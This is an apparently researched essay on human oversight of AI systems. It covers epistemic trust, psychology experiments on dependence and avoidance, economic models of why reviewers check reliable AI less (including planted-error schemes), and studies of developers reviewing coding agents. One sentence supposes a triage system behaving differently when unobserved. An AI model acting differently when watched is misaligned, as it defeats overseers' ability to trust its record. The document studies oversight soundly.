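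A customer who can't repair a system alone can sometimes get it repaired by complaining. Suppose a hospital can't withdraw its system, an undetected flaw would cost it $100,000, and a well-documented complaint would cost $10,000. If the supplier has a 50% chance of responding with a free repair, complaining about a flaw saves the hospital $40,000 on average. If the probability of a flaw is q = 0.1, finding out whether there is one is therefore worth $4,000. If the chance of a free repair is only 10%, the hospital gains nothing by complaining or by finding out.

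Suppliers have most reason to listen to customers who might leave, so the hospitals that most need to complain, because they can't easily switch, are often the easiest to ignore. Good evidence can partly make up for this. A supplier may dismiss nurses' unease about its system, but it would find it harder to dismiss a list of forty patients with chest pain whom the system ranked too low. A regulator, a court or a newspaper could also use that list. Hirschman also warned that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave. If the hospitals with the best technical staff switch suppliers, those that remain may lack the expertise to make a convincing complaint.

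Hirschman at first assumed that voice, or complaining, takes time, effort and sometimes money, while exit, or leaving, generally takes none of these. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, made him reconsider. Some people value speaking out for its own sake, and they may study a system closely even when they have little chance of changing it.

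### Whether trust can replace understanding

People constantly rely on things they don't understand, and it would be foolish to stop. Hardwig (1985) defended such reliance in *Epistemic Dependence*. A patient may have no evidence of her own about her irregular heartbeat, but she can have good reason to believe that her doctor has some. If she diagnosed herself, she would probably get it wrong. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

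Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. He suggested that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member.

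This argument seems to favour trusting an AI system that is better at triage than any person, but Hardwig required the chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence. He also accepted that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert they suspect of being biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the expert's argument themselves. Trust therefore lets most people rely on something without understanding it, provided that somebody else does.

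In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts should still aim to think for themselves. If ten doctors all repeat what the same AI system told them, their patient gets one opinion rather than the ten she would get if they examined her separately and agreed.

An AI system's record could show that it is trustworthy even if nobody could explain how it works. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that trust should depend on conditions such as proven reliability in the relevant field and openness about limitations, and that it is reasonable to withhold trust from a system that doesn't meet them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly says that users should know well enough what a technology can and can't do. Knowing this is already a kind of understanding, because it lets people predict when the system will work.

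Building such a record takes a lot of checking. If doctors reviewed 3,000 of the triage system's decisions and found no serious errors, the hospital could be about 95 per cent confident that the system made fewer than one serious error per 1,000 decisions. With 100,000 patients a year, that could still mean almost 100 serious errors annually. The record is also weak evidence of how the system will perform after a software update or in an epidemic, and it could be misleading if the system behaved differently when doctors weren't checking.

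An explanation may not always be available as an alternative to trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for a path through a network of knowledge. The search can fail even if both sides communicate perfectly and want the same thing, and it may be harder when the explainer knows more. If this is right, people will sometimes have to either trust an AI system or do without it. That wouldn't make the system trustworthy, but people may still be able to check its answers without an explanation.

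### Doctors and parents

Patients seldom understand their treatment, but they aren't relying on the doctor alone. As *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) points out, someone who takes a prescribed drug also trusts the companies that make it and the systems that oversee health care. The doctor trained under other doctors who could see her mistakes, and she can lose her licence. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that relying on human experts is acceptable because somebody in the community understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When an AI system produces a result that no human understands, the community has no such person to question.

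Doctors can also care about their patients. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems have no goodwill towards people and no motive to act in their interests, so people can rely on them but can't trust them as they would a person. Many patients would still choose an indifferent machine over a kind surgeon with a higher death rate. Goodwill matters more in untested situations, where patients have no death rates to compare.

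An AI system is in one way easier to check than a doctor. A hospital can test it on thousands of invented patients before using it with a real one, and the results apply to every copy of the same version. But those copies also share the same flaws, whereas a thousand doctors are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Young children depend on their parents almost completely and can't judge whether their parents are raising them well. This usually works because most parents love their children. When parents don't, relatives, teachers or a court can step in, because other adults can recognise neglect. If all of humanity depended on AI, there might be no outsiders who could step in. Children also learn to look after themselves as they grow up, while people who depend on AI may lose skills over time.

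An AI that cared about people as parents care about their children might deserve the trust that children place in their parents, but people would first have to find out whether it cared about them in that way. Heidari and Mohseni argue that confirming an AI's reliability and aims requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked. Until such a check can be done without human help, some people have to understand AI well enough to do it.

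### Understanding for its own sake

The formula undervalues understanding for anyone who wants it for its own sake. Astronomers study stars that nobody can move, and Washburn notes that people will even pay for information they can't use. But curiosity needn't grow with dependence. Researchers may pursue the most interesting questions about a model and neglect the hospital's dull problem with chest pain.

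Understanding may also be part of self-government. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They say people should use its vaccines, but nobody would know why the vaccines worked or be able to carry on without the oracle. People can't contest or correct what they don't understand, so such a society would be less able to govern itself.

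In their view, an AI that knew exactly what people wanted wouldn't solve this problem. Even if it could predict an election with certainty, its prediction couldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think the same holds for decisions about which research to pursue and what its findings mean for people.

Heidari and Mohseni don't expect everyone to understand everything, as long as some people in the community do and each generation passes the understanding on. This can fail in mathematics. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, it checked more cases than any person could, but people had designed the strategy. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model. Computers can check many of the proofs,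 but people may not know why the results hold. Heidari and Mohseni would label such results "verified" and reserve "understood" for those that people can explain, defend and contest.

They would still let people use a treatment that had passed clinical trials even if no one could yet explain how it worked, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They admit that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones, and that speed may matter more in an emergency. They would first try to explain the findings whose failure would do the most harm or be hardest to reverse.

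The argument from self-government is more convincing for decisions about what AI should do than for the details of how it works. Voters can decide how much to spend on surgery without knowing how to operate. To govern themselves, they also need the power to change decisions. If a town knows exactly why an AI system keeps cutting off its water but can't overrule it, the town doesn't govern its water supply. Its residents could still use what they know to persuade other towns to join them in demanding the power to overrule it.

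## Whether dependent people look more closely or look away

People don't always want to know the truth about something they rely on, so a hospital might not order an audit of its triage system even after working out that it was worth the money. Psychology experiments on how people treat information about those they depend on have had conflicting results. In some, dependent people carefully study whoever controls their fate, while in others they become more trusting and would rather not know. The experiments involve work partners, judges, universities and governments rather than AI systems, so applying the results to AI takes some care.

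### Watching the people in charge

In *Controlling other people* (1993), the social psychologist Susan Fiske argued that people without power pay close attention to those who have it. An employee whose manager sets the shifts can better predict and influence the manager's decisions by learning what they are like. Stereotypes are too crude for this, so the employee looks for details. The manager has less reason to study the employees, who don't control the manager's prospects. Managers may also have too many people to keep track of, and those who like to dominate may not want to make the effort.

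In two studies with 102 undergraduates, *Outcome dependency and attention to inconsistent information* (Erber and Fiske, 1984) found that students whose outcomes depended on another person paid more attention to information that contradicted their expectations of that person, but no more attention to information that confirmed them. This makes sense because someone who expects a colleague to be careless learns little from another careless mistake, while a piece of careful work might change how the two should work together.

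In *The impression formation processes of asymmetrically dependent individuals*, a master's thesis that Fiske supervised, Stevens (1993) wrote that the dependence in those studies was mutual, and therefore added a one-sided version. Students expected to work with a partner, who didn't exist, to invent educational games for eight-year-olds using wind-up toys. Some students could win a $50 prize for their own work, while others could win only for work done with the partner. In the mutual version the partner could also win a prize, while in the one-sided version the partner received a flat $10 instead.

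The students first saw a report that made the partner look competent or incompetent. They then read ten statements aloud, five flattering and five unflattering, and commented on each. Stevens timed them and counted how often they disputed a statement or made excuses for it.

| Average per student | No dependence | One-sided dependence | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on statements that contradicted the report | 74.2 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
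| Seconds on statements that fitted the report | 79.0 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| Comments explaining away unflattering statements | 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The times differ by only a few seconds, and the differences are less convincing because Stevens excluded ten of the 92 students for taking unusually long. The comments are more striking, because students who needed the partner but weren't needed in return were the least likely to make excuses for the partner's faults.

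### Flattering a judge

Dependent people judge a powerful person less accurately when that person is going to evaluate them. Stevens and Fiske (2000), in *Motivated impressions of a powerholder*, compared people who needed someone's help with a task and people who expected that person to evaluate them. The first group took in information that contradicted their expectations, but the second dismissed negative information and saw the person too favourably.

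Stevens's thesis describes an experiment of the second kind, with 45 students in the analysis. Each expected to discuss ideas with another student, a former teaching assistant. For half of them, the assistant would also decide who won the $20 prizes, and for the rest, a research supervisor would. Some students read a note in which the assistant sounded confident about the discussion, and others read one in which the assistant doubted it would go well for lack of skill. All then read ten comments on the assistant's teaching, five of them critical.

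Students spent about as long on the comments whether or not the assistant would judge them, but those awaiting judgement explained away criticism 3.7 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the others. Stevens also asked the students how well the assistant expected to do in the discussion. Among those who had read the doubtful note, students awaiting judgement answered 6.0 on a nine-point scale, while the others answered 3.6. The students awaiting judgement had misremembered or reinterpreted a plain statement in the assistant's favour.

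Stevens attributes the difference to fear of an incompetent judge. Such a judge might be unfair or unpredictable, and a bad verdict would hurt the student's self-esteem as well as lose them a prize. But Stevens tested the two kinds of dependence in separate experiments, with different prizes and materials, so something other than the prospect of judgement may have caused the difference. The result still shows that people can pay close attention and judge inaccurately. A hospital director, for example, might read a critical audit from cover to cover, looking for reasons to dismiss it.

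### When the powerful notice more

Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, doubted the other half of Fiske's theory, that powerful people pay little attention to those below them. Powerful people usually have duties, which they can't perform well if they know nothing about the people they are responsible for.

In the first of three studies, 82 students role-played by email. Those playing professors received requests from four students, such as to meet about a paper, and decided whether to grant them. Those playing students sent the requests and waited for an answer. A computer program wrote all the replies and gave each of the four correspondents a distinct personality, such as rigid or irresponsible. Across 12 emails, the program included 12 facts that mattered to the requests and 12 that didn't.

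The "professors" later recalled an average of 5.8 of the 12 relevant facts, and the "students" recalled 1.6. The professors were also better at remembering who had said what and at telling the four personalities apart.

The professors had to use the facts to make a decision, whereas the students read them after the decision had been made. To make the comparison fairer, Overbeck and Park ran a second study with judges and attorneys, and asked the attorneys extra questions to make them think more about the judges' replies. The gap in relevant facts recalled narrowed to 5.3 against 2.6. In the third study, powerful participants were worse at judging individuals when the task directed their sense of responsibility towards the organisation.

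Other research supports Fiske. *Power Can Bias Impression Processes* (2000) reports that people with power over internship applications paid more attention to details that fitted a stereotype. Overbeck and Park reply that the time people spend reading something doesn't show what they will remember or believe.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013), in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, list 16 results on whether power helps people read others' thoughts and feelings or take their perspective. Power helped in five, hurt in six and made no significant difference in five. They also cite a meta-analysis, which pooled earlier results and found a small advantage for the powerful. The correlation was 0.07, so power accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in accuracy. *Power and Social Information Processing*, a review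 of this research, concludes that people's goals and the security of their power matter more than how much power they have.

Dependence alone doesn't make people attentive. The students in Overbeck and Park's study depended entirely on the professors' decisions, but a fact they learned at the same time as the decision was of little use to them.

### From confusion to trust

People often know little about large public issues that affect them. In a 2009 survey of Americans, 89 per cent worried about rising fuel costs, but nearly 40 per cent couldn't identify a fossil fuel. Downs would say that learning more wouldn't have been worth the effort. Shepherd and Kay, who cite the survey in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), suspected that some people also find it comforting not to know.

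Their argument draws on two psychological theories. According to system justification theory, people want to see their society as fair and legitimate, so they tend to defend it. According to compensatory control theory, people who feel little control over their own lives find reassurance in believing that something else, such as God or the government, is in control.

Shepherd and Kay combined these ideas into a chain. People who don't understand an issue feel helpless, and therefore dependent on the government to deal with it. Doubting the government would then be frightening, so they trust it more. To protect that trust, they avoid information that might damage it, and so they remain ignorant about the issue. Shepherd and Kay tested parts of the chain in four studies, and in a fifth they tested all of it except the continued ignorance.

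| Study | Participants | What differed between groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 students | Simple or complex description of two experimental fusion technologies | Trust in government bodies to manage them: 5.39 after the simple text, 6.31 after the complex one |
| 2 | 46 students | Simple or complex description of a biofuel | Trust: 4.53 and 5.37. Sense of public dependence on government: 4.28 and 5.13 |
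| 3 | 163 Americans | Oil said to last 40 or 240 years | People who found energy management more complex were keener to avoid the subject, but only when they read that oil would last 40 years |
| 4 | 197 Americans | Simple or complex account of the economy | Among people most affected by the recession, the complex account increased avoidance of negative and vague articles, but not positive ones |
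| 5 | 58 Canadians | Simple or complex account of the economy | Trust: 3.66 and 4.94. Wish to avoid economic news: 2.40 and 3.12 |

The scales for trust and dependence run from 1 to 9, and the scale for avoidance in the fifth study runs from 1 to 7.

Greater trust after a confusing explanation can be rational. As Hardwig argued, people who can't judge something themselves often do well to rely on others who can. But in the second study, people who read the complex description were also more willing to let politicians rather than scientists make the final decisions about energy, which is harder to see as sensible respect for expertise.

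In the third study, Shepherd and Kay tried to separate avoidance from lack of interest by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". The link between finding energy complex and wanting to avoid the subject was more than three times as strong when the shortage was near (0.41 against 0.12, on a standardised scale), and the weaker link could have been due to chance. But Shepherd and Kay didn't assign people to find energy complex, so something else, such as anxiety, might make people both find the subject overwhelming and prefer not to hear about it.

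The fourth study is more encouraging than the rest. People who said the recession affected them directly were generally more interested in reading about the economy. Among those given the simple account, people who felt more affected were also more interested in reading bad news. The complex account removed this link, and it even made people who were barely affected more interested in the negative articles. So having a lot at stake made people curious, provided they felt able to follow the subject.

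That study also helps distinguish avoidance from Downs's sensible ignorance. If people had decided that a confusing subject wasn't worth their time, they should have lost interest in good news as well. They didn't, but Shepherd and Kay analysed each type of article separately and reported no direct test of the difference between the two types.

The fifth study shows how a complex explanation might make people feel dependent. Participants looked at a list of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing food or buying from thrift shops. Those who had read the complex account ticked 5.1 on average, and the others 7.2. People who ticked fewer tended to feel more dependent on the government. Those who had read the complex account still leaned towards wanting to know the news, with an average avoidance score of 3.12 out of 7, below the middle of the scale.

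### Defending what one cannot leave

If dependence makes people more trusting, they should be most lenient towards the particular institution they depend on. In a 2009 experiment by Kay and colleagues, students whom the researchers had made to feel dependent on their university defended a funding policy when it came from the university. They disapproved of the same policy when it came from the government. Students made to feel dependent on the government did the reverse, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*

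People can respond similarly when they feel unable to leave. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments on this. In one, 28 Canadian women read that moving abroad would become either easier or harder, and then that men's starting salaries in Canada were 20 per cent higher than women's. The women who expected leaving to become harder were less likely to blame the gap on a problem with the country's system, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status*.

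Hirschman thought that people who can't leave have more reason to complain, but Laurin and colleagues found that they may instead persuade themselves that there is less to complain about. Both reactions occur. In an earlier thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008), Laurin pointed out that oppressed groups sometimes overthrow governments and underpaid workers go on strike. Laurin proposed that people defend a system mainly when they expect it to last, either because they can't escape it or because it seems unlikely to change. If so, a believable prospect of change might make people more willing to admit that something is wrong.

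The Canadian women did read about the pay gap, so the experiment concerns how people interpret bad news rather than whether they avoid it. The students who made excuses for their judge were also interpreting bad news.

### How well the findings hold up

Many of these experiments were small. With 28 women in two groups, a few unusual answers could change the result. Several of Shepherd and Kay's findings only just met the usual standard for statistical significance, and small studies that barely meet it often exaggerate the size of an effect or report one that isn't there.

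Most of the evidence for avoidance also comes from what people said they wanted. The fourth study came closest to measuring real behaviour, because participants believed that their ratings would help decide which article they had to read. But nobody observed them turning down an article, and Shepherd and Kay acknowledge that they have no long-term data showing that avoidance keeps people uninformed.

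The order of events in the chain is uncertain too. Shepherd and Kay assigned the descriptions at random, so they can conclude that a complex description increased both trust and avoidance, but not that trust caused the avoidance. Other orders they tried in the fifth study fitted the data less well, but 58 people is a small sample for such a comparison.

Some later tests have not supported compensatory control theory. In a 2008 study, Kay and colleagues reported that people turned more to a controlling God after a threat to their sense of control. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* describes an attempt to repeat this with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The threat had no such effect in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control believed more in a controlling God, but this was not true of the Dutch. *God and the government*, an entry in FORRT's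 catalogue of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2008 study and marks it as failed.

The attempt concerned God rather than trust in government, so it doesn't directly contradict Shepherd and Kay, but it weakens one of the theories they relied on. Other research is mixed. In *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, Goode, Keefer and Molina found that Americans believed more strongly that hard work guarantees success after a threat to their control. In *Compensatory Control Theory and Public Opinion on Nuclear Policy*, Anderson and Reedy (2019) found mixed support for the theory in a national survey about storing nuclear waste. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) suggest that culture affects whether people find a loss of control threatening and how they respond.

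In 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported, from a sample of 90 students, that people rely on their trust in the authorities to judge a risk only when they feel they know little about it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people about 33 risks, and their results contradicted this. In further analyses, which they hadn't planned in detail beforehand, a lack of personal control seemed to matter instead. If that holds up, giving people some say over a risk might change how they rely on the authorities more than teaching them about it would.

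### What separates attention from avoidance

The difference between individuals and institutions can't explain much of the conflict between these results. People might study individuals but trust institutions, because a work partner has a personality to learn about, whereas an energy ministry is made up of many strangers. But Stevens's students flattered an individual, the teaching assistant who would judge them. Shepherd and Kay also cite research on couples which found that people who feel dependent on a partner emphasise the partner's good qualities and find something positive in the bad ones.

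Whether people can influence the outcome explains more. Students who would be working with a partner could adapt to the partner's weaknesses. Overbeck and Park's professors could use what they learned to make decisions, while their students could only wait for the answer. People who feel trapped in a country, or baffled by its economy, see little they can do about its problems. This fits the idea that information is valuable only to someone who can act on it. The students awaiting judgement are an exception. An accurate view of the assistant might have helped them prepare for the discussion, but they still formed a flattering one.

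That exception may be due to the threat in the information, since the assistant's faults made a fair verdict seem less likely. The same explanation fits the third and fourth of Shepherd and Kay's studies, in which people avoided information about an imminent shortage and articles that might contain bad news. But threats don't always make people look away. An incompetent partner was bad news for students who needed that partner to win $50, yet those students made the fewest excuses. And the people hit hardest by the recession wanted to read bad news just after reading an account of the economy they could follow.

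The results make most sense if people's responses depend on both threat and influence. People seem to look closely at bad news if they can use it, and otherwise to avoid or excuse it. They may ignore information that is neither threatening nor useful, as Overbeck and Park's students seem to have done. The students awaiting judgement fit this pattern only if they felt unable to protect themselves from an unfair verdict, which Stevens didn't test.

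This explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it needs its own test. Shepherd and Kay's fourth study comes closest, because it gave people a simple or complex account of the economy and measured how much the recession affected them. But feeling able to follow an account of the economy is different from being able to do something about a recession.

### Which side AI systems resemble

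A programmer using an AI coding assistant is in much the same position as Stevens's students were with their partner. She can learn where it makes mistakes, give it different tasks or try another assistant. If the experiments are a guide, she has good reason to notice when it does something she didn't expect.

A job applicant scored by an AI system is more like the students awaiting judgement. He might convince himself that the system is fair because it would be upsetting to think otherwise. But rejection by a machine may hurt his self-esteem less than rejection by a person, and he would then have less motive to believe the system is fair.

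For most people, AI that runs public services or large parts of the economy would be more like the government in Shepherd and Kay's studies. People couldn't easily opt out of it, would struggle to follow a technical explanation of it, and would have little influence over it as individuals. So the experiments give more reason to expect close attention from individual users of AI than from a population that depends on it.

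Among people who depend on the same AI system, some can act on news of its flaws and others can't. A nurse who can overrule a triage system can use the news that it misjudges chest pain. A patient in the waiting room can only worry about it, and may prefer to believe that the hospital is dealing with the problem.

People who depend on AI may trust its regulators rather than the AI itself. Shepherd and Kay's first study measured trust in the government bodies that would manage fusion power, not trust in fusion power itself. A confusing account of AI might similarly leave people suspicious of the technology but more confident that regulators were dealing with it. That confidence could still reduce the pressure on regulators to find out whether they were actually dealing with it.

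If the findings carry over to AI, companies and governments should be careful how they explain it. A technical report on a model's faults could help engineers while leaving the public more trusting and less curious. Shepherd and Kay suggest that educators make issues easy to understand and emphasise their local and individual causes. Telling people what they can do might also help, since participants in the fifth study who saw fewer options tended to feel more dependent. For example, a hospital could tell patients in plain words that its AI system sometimes underrates chest pain and they can ask a nurse to check.

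Kay and colleagues' experiment with the university suggests another risk, that a hospital that depends on one company's triage system might excuse a fault it would criticise in a rival's. Researchers could test this by showing hospital managers the same error report under different suppliers' names. They could also tell some managers that the hospital could switch systems within a month and others that it was tied to its supplier for ten years, then see which managers asked to read the full report.

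## Why a more reliable system is checked less

A nurse who can overrule the triage system, and who isn't afraid of what she might find, may still not check its rankings. Each check takes a few minutes, and if the system is nearly always right, nearly all checks change nothing. This would be true even if the hospital could replace the system tomorrow. But hospitals mostly come to depend on systems that work well, so the people who depend most on a system will often have the least reason to check any one of its outputs.

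### Employers who might prefer a worse AI

The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate to this problem. In their version, an AI finds the boss's best option with probability E, without any effort, and a human worker decides how hard to study the options. If the AI has the final say, the worker's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. He therefore studies up to the point where

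g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

Here e is his chance of learning what the options are worth, g′(e) is the burden of raising that chance slightly, and b is what he gains from getting his favourite option. As E rises, he studies the options less. Athey and colleagues worry that such workers will "fall asleep at the wheel".

An employer can therefore lose by introducing AI. Suppose the best option is worth $100 to a hospital, the worker's favourite is worth $80, and doing nothing is worth nothing. In the simplest version of the model, the worker's effort e equals 1 − E. Without AI, he always learns what the options are worth and the hospital gets $80. With an AI that finds the best option half the time, he succeeds in only half of the remaining cases, and the hospital gets

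0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $80 = $70.

The hospital should buy this AI only if it finds the best option more than 75 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent the hospital gets about $91, although the worker has almost stopped studying.

The hospital could instead let the worker decide, and use the AI's choice only when he has found nothing. He would study harder, but still less than he would without the AI, because its choice would often suit him well enough. Athey and colleagues point out that the employer might then gain from an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the worker dislikes so much that he studies harder to avoid them.

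These odd results arise only if the worker wants roughly what the employer wants and his effort falls steeply as the AI improves. If his aims are very different, his effort is worth little to the employer, so the employer should want the better AI. The model also leaves out pay, so the employer has no way to reward him for studying.

### Accepting worse advice to save effort

Someone who has the final say, and knows that her own judgement is better than the AI's, can still have good reason to accept the AI's advice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ if she works the answer out herself. (The letters have different meanings here from those in earlier formulas.) The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she would be right with probability P_H. Thinking for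 herself raises her chance of being right by P_H − P_AI, and being right instead of wrong is worth γ + β to her. She therefore accepts the AI's advice when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose she would be right 95 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. If λ = 1 and γ + β = 10, she accepts advice from any AI that is right at least 85 per cent of the time, so she accepts this one. By thinking for herself, she would gain 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average but lose λ = 1. Telling her more about the AI's weaknesses wouldn't change her decision, because she already knows that she is more accurate. She would think for herself only if γ + β, the gap between reward and penalty, were more than 20.

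Whether she is making a mistake depends on who else could lose from a wrong answer. If the 10 includes everyone's losses, she is right to save herself the effort. But a nurse on a fixed salary may lose very little when she ranks a patient wrongly, while the patient could lose a great deal and would want her to think.

Holstein and colleagues suggest paying a bonus to people who work out the right answer themselves. In this example, a bonus of λ/P_H, or about 1.05, would make her choose whichever judgement was more accurate, her own or the AI's. They tested the idea on 180 people in the United States, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. Participants could accept that answer or choose one of 16 categories themselves.

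One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they chose the answer themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for choosing the right answer themselves, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
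| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer themselves, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus helped on the photographs where human judgement was most useful, but people in that group worked more slowly and reported a heavier mental load. Multiplying accuracy by photographs completed suggests they got about 15 right each, compared with 16 in the group without a bonus.

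Some participants admitted that they already agreed with the AI and chose to answer for themselves only to collect the bonus. An employer who pays for independent judgement may have trouble telling such judgement from copying. To target the bonus well, the employer also needs to know in advance where the AI is likely to be wrong.

### Pay that rises as errors become rarer

An employer could pay people for being right instead of judging how they reach their answers. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, showed in 2025 that this becomes very expensive as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

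Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a reviewer can catch 80 per cent of its errors by making an effort that she values at 80 cents per case. Her check turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability 0.8(1 − a). If she earns R for each right answer, the check is worth her while only if 0.8(1 − a)R is at least 80 cents, which means

R ≥ $1/(1 − a).

The reviewer would need to be paid $1 if the AI were always wrong. She needs $10 when a = 0.9, $100 when a = 0.99, and $1,000 when a = 0.999. Nearly all of this money rewards her for the AI's work. At a = 0.99, on average, a reviewer who never looks at the cases collects $99 per case, and one who checks every case collects $99.80. The extra 80 cents only just makes up for the effort of checking.

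Checking a random sample of a reviewer's answers doesn't solve the problem, because she would still earn the reward for most cases she hadn't looked at. Yin and colleagues prove that as the system becomes more accurate, the pay needed to get reviewers to check it grows without limit under any scheme that depends only on whether answers are right, including one that compares reviewers with each other. A different scheme might slow the growth. For reviewers who don't mind risk, the proven minimum only doubles as the system's accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.99, whereas a fixed reward per right answer has to rise tenfold.

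The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. An employer who could fine the reviewer $100 for each wrong answer would give her the same motive without paying her $100 for each right one. But even with an honest effort, she would miss a fifth of the errors, and the fines would cost her an average of 20 cents per case. She might also start hiding errors. The model also leaves out conscience. Many nurses would check a patient's ranking without a bonus, but conscience may not keep them alert through hundreds of correct rankings.

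Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three ways a firm might respond. It could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues predicted the last choice from a model that did not include pay.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of cases where the right answer is already known, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. Suppose 5 per cent of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is $20. A reviewer who checks every case and corrects 80 per cent of the planted errors earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 = 80 cents per case, which covers her effort. She earns the same amount whether the AI is right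 90 per cent of the time or 99.9 per cent.

The method also has drawbacks. Somebody has to prepare the planted cases, and reviewers spend time on them without producing anything new. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues think planted cases would be hardest to recognise if they reused real AI errors that people had since corrected. The method would be especially difficult to use in a hospital, because a false ranking could harm a real patient, and a nurse would notice that an invented patient wasn't in the waiting room. Planting errors would be easier in a later review of old cases.

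Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations, without real reviewers. The simulations used data from a survey after the 2020 American election and from research on proteins, and assumed that workers respond to pay exactly as the theory predicts. Planted errors, combined with a method for choosing which items people should label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 per cent on the survey data and 70 per cent on the protein data.

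Wharton also recommends AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose a triage system makes ten errors in every 1,000 cases. If the errors could be in any of them, the reviewer in the example needs $100 per right answer to make checking worthwhile. If all ten are among the 50 patients with chest pain, the system is wrong in a fifth of those cases, so $5 per right answer is enough to make her check them, and she can skip the other 950. Research that explains where a model fails can therefore make human checking cheaper even if it removes no errors.

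### How developers check AI agents

AI agents plan and carry out tasks with many steps, so their users have much more to check than a single answer. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents to write software, and found that much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers limited what the agent could delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces, but they rarely watched it work.

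Developers did review the finished code, but often with shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries of the changes. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent because they couldn't judge its work. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Some of this was deliberate. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. The interviews can't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much less capable than now.

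An experiment gives a better idea of what such shortcuts miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied tests caught in two, and had an error that the tests missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

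Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required tests, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the error. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

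A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could be much smaller in a larger study. Participants also fixed more hidden errors after the researchers had shown them their results, going from 28 per cent in the first half of the session to 51 per cent in the second, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

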